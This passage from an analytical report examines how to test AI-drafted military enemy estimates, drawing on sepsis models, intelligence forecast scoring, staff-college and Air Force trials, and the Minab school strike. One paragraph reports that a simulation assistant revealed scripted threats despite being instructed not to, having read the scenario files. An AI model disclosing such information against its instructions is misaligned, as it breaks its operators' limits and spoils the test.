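Later studies confirmed the low score. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three of them, covering 922,754 cases, and found a score of 0.65. Epic's spokesperson replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies in the review concerned first-generation models, which is a fair point. In 2022 Epic released a second version of the sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new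 version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old one scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits. False alarms remained common. With the alert set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

Wong and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in their reference. They counted a patient as having sepsis if an organ was failing and a doctor had ordered both a culture, such as a blood culture, and repeated doses of antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which can add a sepsis case to the record and make the alert look correct. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised counts as not having it, so if the model also missed it, the miss looks correct.

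Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests that the new alerts were not adding many cases to the records. This evidence is limited because the old version also sent alerts, which could have affected the earlier records in the same way. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the hospital system. The study was not designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

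### When treatment changes the outcome

A correct warning can look wrong if doctors act on it. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without treatment, 40 of the 100 would deteriorate, along with 10 of the other 900. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the 40 cases. In the record, 20 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorated, so 20% of alerts came true instead of 40%. Sensitivity is 67% (20 of 30) instead of 80% (40 of 50), although the model's predictions are the same. If treatment had prevented all 40 cases, both figures would be 0%.

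Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, showed by simulation how a hospital could mistake this success for a decline and abandon a useful model. They considered several ways of avoiding the mistake:

- A hospital could hide the predictions for some randomly chosen patients and compare the outcomes. This works, but it is hard to justify once doctors rely on the model.
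- It could check whether patients do better overall. But they might do better for other reasons, or fail to improve because doctors ignored good predictions.
- It could estimate how many cases the treatment prevented and add them back. Ansari and colleagues' own method does this and recovered the true figures in simulations.

The last method requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works, which assumes that no unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients affects the result. Nobody can fully test that assumption. However, if the model influences doctors only through its alerts, the records of patients without an alert remain reliable, because those patients received the same care they would have received without the model.

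Treatment decisions can also make a harmful prediction model look successful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients unnecessary radiotherapy. The hospital builds a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it would have helped. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survived for six months when treated. Without treatment, only 20% of the second group do. The model now separates the two groups better than before, and someone who checked only its accuracy would consider it a success.

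Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved, for the simple situations they analysed, that a model is useless for choosing treatment if its probabilities match the outcomes both before and after its introduction, because it has changed nothing. So a hospital can't judge a prediction model by its accuracy alone. It also needs to know what doctors did in response and how the treatment affects patients.

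### Scoring intelligence forecasts

Many intelligence forecasts can be checked against whether the event happened. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected every judgment in about six years of reports by 15 Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. In internal versions of the reports, the analysts had given numerical probabilities for most of their unconditional forecasts, such as a one in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' unit then determined what had happened.

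Mandel and Barnes could score only 39% of the judgments:

| | Judgments remaining | Share of all judgments |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 | 100% |
| Forecasts that did not depend on an "if" | 2,315 | 60% |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 | 50% |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 | 40% |
| Forecasts left after minor exclusions | 1,514 | 39% |

About a quarter of the judgments explained something, such as why a government had acted as it did, and 15% had the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Others used words such as "could" or "might", which the unit considered too vague to convert into a number. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had unclear outcomes, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough.

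The scored forecasts were very good. In 94% of cases, either the event happened and the analyst had rated it more likely than not, or it didn't happen and the analyst hadn't. The area under the curve, the measure used for the sepsis models, was 0.94. Mandel and Barnes also used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The analysts averaged 0.074, while always forecasting the overall frequency of events would have scored 0.24.

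The intelligence forecasters were mainly underconfident. Events they rated as 75% likely happened closer to 90% of the time, and Mandel and Barnes could correct much of the error afterwards by moving the probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. An organisation can find such a pattern only if it records its forecasts and compares them with what happened.

The unscored forecasts could have included many failures, so Mandel and Barnes repeated the calculation with some of them included. Counting every vaguely worded forecast as fifty-fifty raised the Brier score only to 0.097, and giving partial credit for unclear outcomes raised it to 0.090. These tests are reasonable, but they can't show whether analysts chose vague words when they were most likely to be wrong.

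The questions may also have been easy. Most countries don't start a war in any given six months, so always forecasting no change might do well too. But the analysts did nearly as well on the forecasts that experts had classed as harder, with an area under the curve of 0.91 compared with 0.97 for the easier ones. A later study by the same researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, addressed this objection with another 3,622 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely". The researchers could convert 2,013 of them (56%) into numbers, and these were also accurate but too cautious. The reports' key judgments were as accurate as the rest.

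Forecasters outside government can also achieve good scores. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) describes a tournament in which 743 volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Some volunteers were consistently better than others, which would be unlikely if scores mainly reflected luck.

Few intelligence organisations keep such records. Mandel and Barnes list reasons including analysts' reluctance to use numbers, the failure to track outcomes, and probably some worry about the results. Vague words can also cause trouble before anyone scores a forecast. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this as encouragement. The invasion failed, but the phrase was vague enough to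 fit either result.

### Why outcomes are a poor test of an enemy estimate

The Canadian analysts' reports were unlikely to influence the events they forecast, such as the outbreak of a distant war. A staff officer's estimate, by contrast, can change the enemy behaviour it predicts, because the commander who receives it will move troops in front of that enemy.

Suppose a staff issues 20 warnings of attack over a campaign, and the enemy intends to attack in 12 of those cases. The commander reinforces the threatened sector every time, and the enemy sees this and cancels half of the planned attacks. The record then contains six attacks after 20 warnings, so the staff seems to have been right 30% of the time, although it read the enemy's intentions correctly 60% of the time. The same distortion occurs with patients whose treatment worked, but an army has much less chance of correcting it. A hospital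 can estimate a drug's effect from trials with thousands of patients. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how often reinforcement deters an attack, and no commander would leave randomly chosen sectors exposed to find out.

Staff estimates can also be self-fulfilling. If a staff predicts that a village can't be held, the commander may send the reserves elsewhere, and the village falls. The estimate then looks accurate, like the radiotherapy model, although the reserves might have saved the village. Preparing for a predicted attack may also alarm an undecided enemy into launching one.

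Deception makes it hard to tell whether a forecast was right, even after the event. Suppose the staff predicted an attack in the north and the enemy attacked in the south. The preparations in the north may have been a feint that fooled the staff, or the enemy may have planned to attack there and changed its mind, in which case the staff was right when it wrote the estimate. Only captured documents or prisoners are likely to settle this, and perhaps not until long afterwards. An enemy can also manipulate the feedback. If it moves bridging equipment to a river three times and withdraws it each time, a staff that keeps careful scores will learn to discount bridging equipment and may then miss preparations for a real crossing.

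Courses of action are even harder to score, because a commander carries out only one and nobody learns what the others would have achieved. Forecasts about each plan are conditional on its being carried out, and Mandel and Barnes left conditional forecasts out of their scoring. Some could have been scored once their condition was met, but the condition for a rejected plan never is. In medicine, a randomised trial can show what would have happened under the other treatment, at least on average, because thousands of similar patients receive each one. A staff has only one battle, so a victory doesn't show that the AI system recommended the best plan, since another might have won with fewer losses.

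If the most dangerous enemy course of action never happens, that is not evidence of a mistake, because the staff may not have thought it likely.

### Scoring the smaller predictions

An enemy estimate also contains or implies many smaller predictions that a staff can score, such as that a tank battalion will still be in a certain wood at dawn, that fuel trucks will use the eastern bridge tonight, or that artillery will move forward by Thursday. The event template already lists many such signs with places and times, so the staff would mainly have to add a probability to each and record whether it appeared.

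Such predictions avoid some of the difficulties. They come true or fail within hours or days, often before the enemy has time to react to friendly moves. They are also numerous. A staff that wrote 25 every two days would have 350 after four weeks, but might have only one or two predictions of a major attack.

A short record of predictions proves little. If a staff correctly gives a 70% probability to each of 10 independent predictions, anywhere from five to nine could easily come true. With 100 predictions, usually between 61 and 79 would come true, so 50 would be a clear sign of overconfidence. The staff could score the predictions in an AI draft the same way and compare them with predictions that officers wrote down before reading it. The comparison would also show how many mistakes the AI and the officers had in common.

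Some predictions would have no usable result. If no drone or patrol watched the eastern bridge, the staff would not know whether the trucks crossed it, and should record the outcome as unknown, not as a failure. But dropping the unobserved cases can also mislead. If the staff send drones where the draft predicts movement, they will seldom discover movements it missed, which is the same partial verification that made the breast-screening AI look perfect. To find the misses, they would have to send some reconnaissance to places where the draft predicts nothing, which is hard to do when drones are scarce.

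A good score on small predictions is also only weak evidence that the large one is right. An AI system might learn from a month of reports where fuel trucks go at night and still be unable to predict whether the enemy commander will attack. And 350 predictions are less informative than 350 separate tests if many of them depend on one assumption. If a draft wrongly assumes that the enemy is preparing to attack in the north, its forecasts about trucks, artillery and bridging equipment may all fail together, or may all come true if the enemy is staging a feint.

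## Staff trials, surveys and operational use of AI drafts

Since 2024, American staff colleges, a combat brigade and the U.S. Air Force have tried AI systems on military planning tasks. They mostly measured how fast the work went and whether experienced officers thought the results looked right. Testing an enemy estimate would also require comparing its predictions with a record of what an enemy did, and none of these trials reported such a record.

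### Staff college exercises

Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a comparison at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College of two ways to do mission analysis, the planning step in which a staff works out what its orders require, what resources it has and what the enemy might do. Fourteen students did it in the usual way. Two others built AI agents, each a language model with standing instructions and a set of documents for one job. The intelligence agent received the intelligence annex, the base order and the relevant doctrine, and wrote the products about the enemy, including text versions of the situation and event templates. Other agents wrote the rest of the analysis and turned everything into a briefing.

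The 14 students took about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours. The pair took two hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products, or four person-hours. But the article lists no time for checking the AI's work, although it calls human validation essential, and the students also had to prepare graphics and rehearse.

The score measured how closely the AI briefing matched the students' briefing, with 100% meaning an exact match. The AI briefing scored 60%, or 90% without the slides that relied on graphics, which the agents could not draw. Its enemy section scored only 30%, largely for the same reason. The students and the agents had read the same order, so a mistake in its intelligence annex would probably not have lowered the score. An agent that noticed something the students had missed would have lost marks for it. The comparison ended with the briefing, so no opponent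 tested either team's estimate.

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model during four planning exercises in 2024 and 2025. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu 2025) uses the students' survey answers and the vendor's record of how often they used the tool. Neither shows whether the plans were good. Students used the model most during mission analysis and less in later steps. Those who kept using it reported better answers, but Chapa and Cantu suspect these students were simply the more persistent users.

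Students also turned to the model more readily outside their own field. An artillery officer was much keener to use it when the exercise put him in a logistics or information job. The model is a reasonable way to learn the basics, but an officer in an unfamiliar job is the least likely to notice a mistake, as with the inexperienced radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest exercise, where many students worked in their own specialities, they saw little need for the model and often found its answers redundant.

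### A brigade at Fort Polk

Three captains from the 101st Airborne Division, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe how their brigade used AI during a training rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. The staff produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each, which the captains consider much faster than most brigades manage, though there was no comparison brigade.

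The staff kept AI out of course-of-action development. The plans officer worked out each concept at the map with the commander and the operations officer. In one planning cycle, he then talked through the finished concept for 20 minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added details and software transcribed the conversation. Within half an hour, an AI tool turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's format.

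The drafts contained wrong unit names, phase lines in the wrong order, and invented names for control measures (the lines and points on a map that coordinate units). Some march times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors because they could compare a unit's name with the division's order, find a phase line on the map and recalculate a march time from distance and speed. Above all, the officers had made the plan themselves and knew what the order was supposed to contain. Officers checking an enemy estimate lack that knowledge because the plan belongs to the enemy commander.

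The captains credit training and discipline for catching the errors, and they may be right. But they can list only the errors that somebody noticed. Nobody had planted a known number of mistakes, so the share that went unnoticed is unknown.

The brigade's executive officer had an AI tool generate awkward questions for a planning meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. This use needed less checking because a question, even a useless one, can't be false, and the officers had to supply the answers.

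Visiting brigades at Fort Polk fight a resident opposing force, so the staff could have compared each enemy estimate with what that force then did. The captains report no such comparison. That comparison would mainly have tested the officers' judgment, since they had developed the plans by hand.

### The Air Force's planning contests

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which software companies and military planners worked on the same problems. In the second experiment, both groups planned strikes on given targets with given aircraft and weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human planners produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced 10 in about eight seconds.

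Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes a plan that proposed infrared-guided weapons without considering the weather. Cloud can hide a target from an infrared sensor, so the plan might look sound to anyone who had not read the forecast. A general on the project described the errors as subtle rather than blatant, but expected later versions to make fewer. The companies had only two weeks to build their tools.

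The Department of War's account was more favourable, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It also reported that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The two accounts are compatible if the human planners also made many mistakes.

Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each would need more than 100 hours to check one company's solutions, so a staff would have to let software discard most of them. That is reasonable when the software rejects solutions because of fuel, range or weather, which it can check against data that the planning tool did not use.

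The third experiment, in September 2025, produced the best result for AI in any of these trials. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain competed with tools from six companies on problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a drifting warship. Evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans, which took about 19 minutes to make.

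The gap is large, but the conditions favoured the software. The Air Force deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, put the participants under time pressure and gave them about 20 pages of new material, which they often forgot or misremembered. One participant was a junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. The 97% figure is also for the best of six tools, and the company behind it had reorganised all the data and rewritten the narrative documents so that its program could read them. The project's director said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

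A viable plan here means one that the aircraft and weapons could carry out. The Air Force's own account, published by Nellis Air Force Base, lists risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes among the things the software considered. An evaluator can judge these from the briefing documents, which also supplied each weapon's chance of defeating its target. The 97% is therefore good evidence of how well software can turn known facts into a workable plan, but it provides very little evidence about whether software can predict an opponent's response.

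The speed figures come from the service that runs the programme and from companies that hope to sell to it. The difference between eight seconds and 16 minutes is too large to be an artefact, but neither experiment reported the time until an officer could responsibly use the plan, which is what matters to a headquarters.

### Trials with a simulated opponent

The British study *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring results. Ten employees of CAE, a company that makes military simulators, had to protect a sensitive site, though none had military experience. They directed a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle in response to intruders, attacks and false alarms. In half of the sessions, a language-model assistant suggested which unit to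 send next and answered questions.

With five threats in ten minutes, the assistant made no clear difference. With 14 threats, participants investigated 83.6% of them without the assistant and 67.1% with it, but resolved about the same share (42.1% without it and 41.4% with it). Eye tracking suggested that they investigated fewer because they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text and about a quarter less time watching the map. Checking a draft also takes attention, and in a busy command post that may leave less for watching for new reports.

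The researchers thought most of the assistant's suggestions were credible. But it invented a main entrance on the north side of the site, which faced the water, and told one participant that more armed units were available when there was only one. The finding is more believable because CAE built the assistant and had little reason to publish a disappointing result. However, the study had only ten participants, all beginners, and the interface was a prototype.

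Even in this simulation, the enemy could not adapt, and threats appeared at set times whatever the participant did. The assistant could sometimes reveal them in advance, even when instructed not to, because one of its models had read the scenario files. Tests of AI estimates against scripted scenarios have to rule this out, since a model that has read the script can appear to predict the enemy very well.

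Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025. In the first, a team planning a campaign in the Pacific asked Donovan, an AI system from Scale AI, for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed this about half an hour into the game, and one member still defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay". Wilcox and Metcalf think the plan had fixed the team's ideas too early and nearly made them lose the game. Information contradicting the plan was available, so this was an ordinary commission error.

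In the second exercise, student strategists wrote policy proposals for responding to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and the AI did not bring it up. The lead facilitator noticed the omission because earlier groups of students had discussed Taiwan when it was more prominent in the news. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent, though they call the evidence anecdotal. One exercise can't support so broad a claim, especially since Donovan ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer models have far surpassed. A simpler explanation is that the AI had the same papers as the students and no instruction to look beyond them, while the facilitator remembered other classes.

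| Trial | Who took part | What the AI produced | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army staff college | 14 students against two with AI agents | Mission analysis, including an enemy estimate | Time; likeness to the students' briefing |
| Marine staff college | A small number of students in four exercises | Answers to planners' questions | Usage records; students' own ratings |
| Brigade at Fort Polk | One brigade staff | Draft orders, task lists and questions | Time; errors noticed by section chiefs |
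| Air Force, second experiment | Human planners and company software | Strike plans | Time; evaluators' judgment of viability |
| Air Force, third experiment | American, Canadian and British personnel and six companies' tools | Plans for varied air and naval problems | Time; evaluators' judgment of viability |
| British simulation | Ten company employees | Suggested next steps | Scripted threats investigated and resolved |
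| Army War College | Teams of officers in two exercises | A campaign plan and policy options | Observers' impressions |

Several of these trials used models from 2024 and early 2025. Current models probably invent fewer entrances and confuse fewer units, but a better model would not provide the missing standard of comparison, which depends on whether the organisers record what the opponent does.

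### Cadets and aircraft silhouettes

The largest study of how military users respond to advice measured something narrower than planning. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point a test that members of the public in nine countries had taken in 2022. They compared the cadets with 702 of those people, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

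Participants judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the tail. They did this in ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each. After answering, they usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers had decided at random whether the advice would be right.

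The cadets switched to a wrong answer recommended by the AI in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right, so this mistake was impossible. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public when they counted only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores.

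The cadets' greater skill at the task may explain part of the difference. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified only 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little to check the advice against and loses nothing by following it. The difference between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped, but they did not assign anyone to receive that training. The cadets also took the test three years later than the public, after language models had become familiar.

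The study also reports that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure may be too high. The researchers say they analysed only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. With AI advice in four of every nine cases, 236 cadets in five easy rounds would have received advice about 524 times, and the analysis covers 516 rounds. Advice whose correctness is random should contradict a participant only about half the time, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected good advice.

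Another result is more useful for military training. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested than when they described it as still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or a machine. Considering a test record is sensible for aircraft recognition, but, as Pfaff argues, there may be no comparable record for predictions of enemy intent.

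Kahn and colleagues scored the two kinds of mistake only in the five easier rounds, where all three features gave enough information to identify the aircraft. In the harder rounds one feature was completely hidden, so participants could not confirm the advice by eye. Excluding those rounds was a sound choice for measuring automation bias, but they most resemble a staff officer's problem with an estimate of intent, although even in them the aircraft was already either friendly or hostile.

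### Maven and the campaign against Iran

The American military used AI on a much larger scale in the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Citing senior officials, Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. According to a Pentagon official cited by Klare, Maven also generated courses of action for the units carrying out strikes.

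*Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that U.S. Central Command used Claude, the language model integrated into Maven, for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Hours before the strikes, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, but it was too deeply built into military systems to remove quickly.

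An enemy estimate is a kind of intelligence assessment, so officers may well have used AI drafts like those the staff colleges tested. These accounts contain no example of such an assessment and do not describe how officers checked one or whether its predictions came true. The use of AI in a real war is strong evidence that commanders find it useful, but it does not show that its judgments of the enemy were correct.

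Claims for Maven, like those for the Air Force's tools, are mostly about speed. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that a U.S. Army corps using Maven matched, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much else changed over the next two decades, including sensors and communications, so the software can't explain the whole difference. The military and its contractors also stand to benefit from such figures. The figures measure how many targets a headquarters can process, not how many it identifies correctly.

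### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. According to news reports, it killed between about 170 and 180 people, most of them children. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards naval facility.

There is good physical evidence that the United States fired. Just Security reports that video located by the investigative group Bellingcat shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring naval facility that day, and that munitions experts found the fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the conflict known to operate these missiles.

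The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, possibly because of outdated targeting data. A Washington Post report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), gave the same finding, citing a U.S. official and a person familiar with the targeting. Both newspapers relied on anonymous sources, so readers can't tell whether the reports are independent or came from the same people.

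The Pentagon was slow to say more. On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Egypt Independent reported that, according to members of Congress, the investigating officer had submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held it since. By early July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported on 13 July that lawmakers were still demanding the findings.

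Several later reports describe checks that could have prevented the strike on the Minab school. The Washington Post found that satellite images showed separate entrances to the school from 2015 or 2016 and a play area by 2017. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but the analyst's note did not reach the people who needed it, partly because military computer systems did not exchange information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that the software used to develop targets carried alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had ignored repeated warnings for "expediency".

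Whether AI played any part is less clear. Livingstone (2026) reported in March, in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, that more than 120 House Democrats had asked whether Maven identified the school as a target. According to the New York Times, investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. The newspaper added that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The two accounts may differ mainly in what they count as a target, and neither shows that an AI system put the school on a target list.

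Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the mistake to people working from outdated information. Their account fits the other reports, although officials who had recently adopted an AI system might prefer this explanation. AI could also have contributed indirectly if faster targeting left less time to review each site, but the published evidence does not settle this.

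### Checking a target and checking an intention

If the reports are right, the mistake in Minab was that a database still listed the building as part of a military site years after it had become a school. Reviewers who relied on the same old information would have missed the error. Recent satellite images, public information about the school and the analyst's note could each have revealed it.

Checking a target against imagery can be hard because a school and an office block can look alike from above, clouds can hide both, and an enemy can disguise a headquarters. In Minab, though, reviewers would have had a good chance of finding the mistake by comparing new images with old ones. Software could also detect that the record needed checking by comparing two dates. But if thousands of targets carried the same alert, officers may have stopped noticing it, much as Skitka's students got no benefit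 from the word "Verify" on every instruction.

An AI draft might instead have predicted that the commander of the neighbouring naval facility would send boats against American ships within 48 hours. Fresh images of boats and fuel trucks at the pier would fit an attack, an exercise or a commander who was still undecided. There might be no alert about old data either, since every report behind the prediction could be from that morning.

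Video, missile fragments and the dead children made the error in Minab clear within days. If American missiles had destroyed the boats at the pier, people might never have learned whether the commander meant to use the boats.

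## Experiments on checking without an independent source

A staff that can't get a new observation before the commander decides can still examine an AI draft. The staff can ask a second language model the same question, look for contradictions, and trace each sentence to a report. Officers can write their own estimates first, list rival explanations, or test the plan against a simulated enemy. Experimenters have measured how most of these methods affect people's accuracy, though rarely with military staffs.

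Suppose an enemy brigade north of a river can cross at a mill or at a ferry landing 30 kilometres downstream. An AI draft predicts that it will cross at the mill on Thursday night, supported by an artillery battalion, and cites five reports:

1. A signals unit intercepted a radio message ordering a bridging company to reach the mill by Friday night.
2. The division's daily summary mentions the order.
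3. An allied intelligence cell mentions the order and credits "a reliable source".
4. A neighbouring brigade mentions the order and credits "multiple sources".
5. A patrol saw trucks carrying bridge sections on a road that leads to both crossing places.

The draft gives the wrong night and includes an artillery battalion that no report mentions. It gives a 70% chance of a crossing at the mill, a 30% chance of one at the ferry landing and a 30% chance of no crossing this week, which adds up to 130%. It also counts the first four reports as separate evidence, although they all repeat one message. The staff has no way to see the most serious mistake. The enemy sent the message to be overheard and will cross at the ferry landing.

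### Asking a second model

An officer can give the same five reports to a language model from another company and compare the answers. The comparison will probably reveal a mistake that only the first model made, such as the artillery battalion, but it won't reveal a mistake that both models made or a false report among the five.

Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Across 349 models on another, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.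 One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any connection. An army that buys two products might therefore get two nearly identical models.

The 60% covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so a second model may miss a smaller share of the first one's errors. Suppose two models each get 10 questions in 100 wrong, both are wrong on five, and they choose the same wrong answer on three of those. Their overlap is three out of five, or 60%, but an officer who compares their answers sees a disagreement on seven of the first model's 10 mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that also counts the questions only one model got wrong. It divides the cases in which both models give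 the same wrong answer by the cases in which at least one is wrong, which here gives three out of 15, or 20%.

Adding models and taking a vote may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but someone who didn't already know the law couldn't tell which. When a single model dissents, rereading the reports is probably better than outvoting it.

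A second model can also be a poor judge of a better one. When Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked some of their right answers as wrong.

These tests used questions with known answers, and the models did not depend on a shared set of reports that might be false. In the river example, a second model would probably get the night right and leave out the artillery. But it would still predict a crossing at the mill, because four of its five reports point there.

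### Looking for contradictions

An officer can also ask one model the same question several times, or in different wordings. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, the model may be repeating a mistake.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people collected for a graduate computer science course by asking OpenAI models hard science and mathematics questions 50 times each. Models were more likely to be right when they gave the same answer more often, but the relationship was weak. GPT-4.1, the largest model in the main comparison, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the science cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A smaller version repeated itself less and was about as accurate. Newer models are much better, so the 48% is out of date, but a model that has learned something false may still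 repeat it every time.

Ding also shuffled the answer options and found that some of this consistency came from an option's position in the list. Rewording a question is therefore a better test than repeating it. An officer could ask where the brigade will cross, and then ask what the reports would look like if it planned to cross at the ferry landing. The first model might output Thursday once and Friday the next time, which would expose the wrong date.

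Probabilities allow a stricter test. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a test in which a gambler bets against a model at the odds the model considers fair. If the gambler can profit whatever happens, the model's probabilities contradict each other. The river draft fails this test because the gambler could use its probabilities to sell three bets for $70, $30 and $30, each paying $100 if its outcome occurs. Only one can occur, so the gambler collects $130 and pays out at most $100. The same method can test predictions that depend on each other. If a draft gives an 80% chance that the bridging company reaches the river, and a 50% chance of a crossing if it does, the chance of both has to be 40%.

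Human analysts fail such tests too. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts statistics about four tribes and asked how likely a detainee was to belong to each. On average, an analyst's four probabilities totalled more than 150%. Changing each analyst's figures as little as possible to make them total 100% reduced the average error by 35%. Averaging the corrected figures of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61%, with most of the extra gain coming from combining the first two or three people. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, found that brief instruction also made 43 analysts' probabilities more consistent.

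Part of this gain is only arithmetic, since random numbers also came closer to the right answers once they totalled 100%. In the river draft, the correction subtracts 10 points from each figure, leaving the mill at 60% and the ferry landing and no crossing at 20% each. The figures are now consistent, but the probability of the ferry landing, where the crossing will really happen, has fallen from 30% to 20%.

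### Tracing sentences to their sources

An officer can look up the report behind each sentence. In the river example, this corrects the night and removes the artillery battalion within minutes. Tracing each report to the original observation would then show that the first four reports are the same message.

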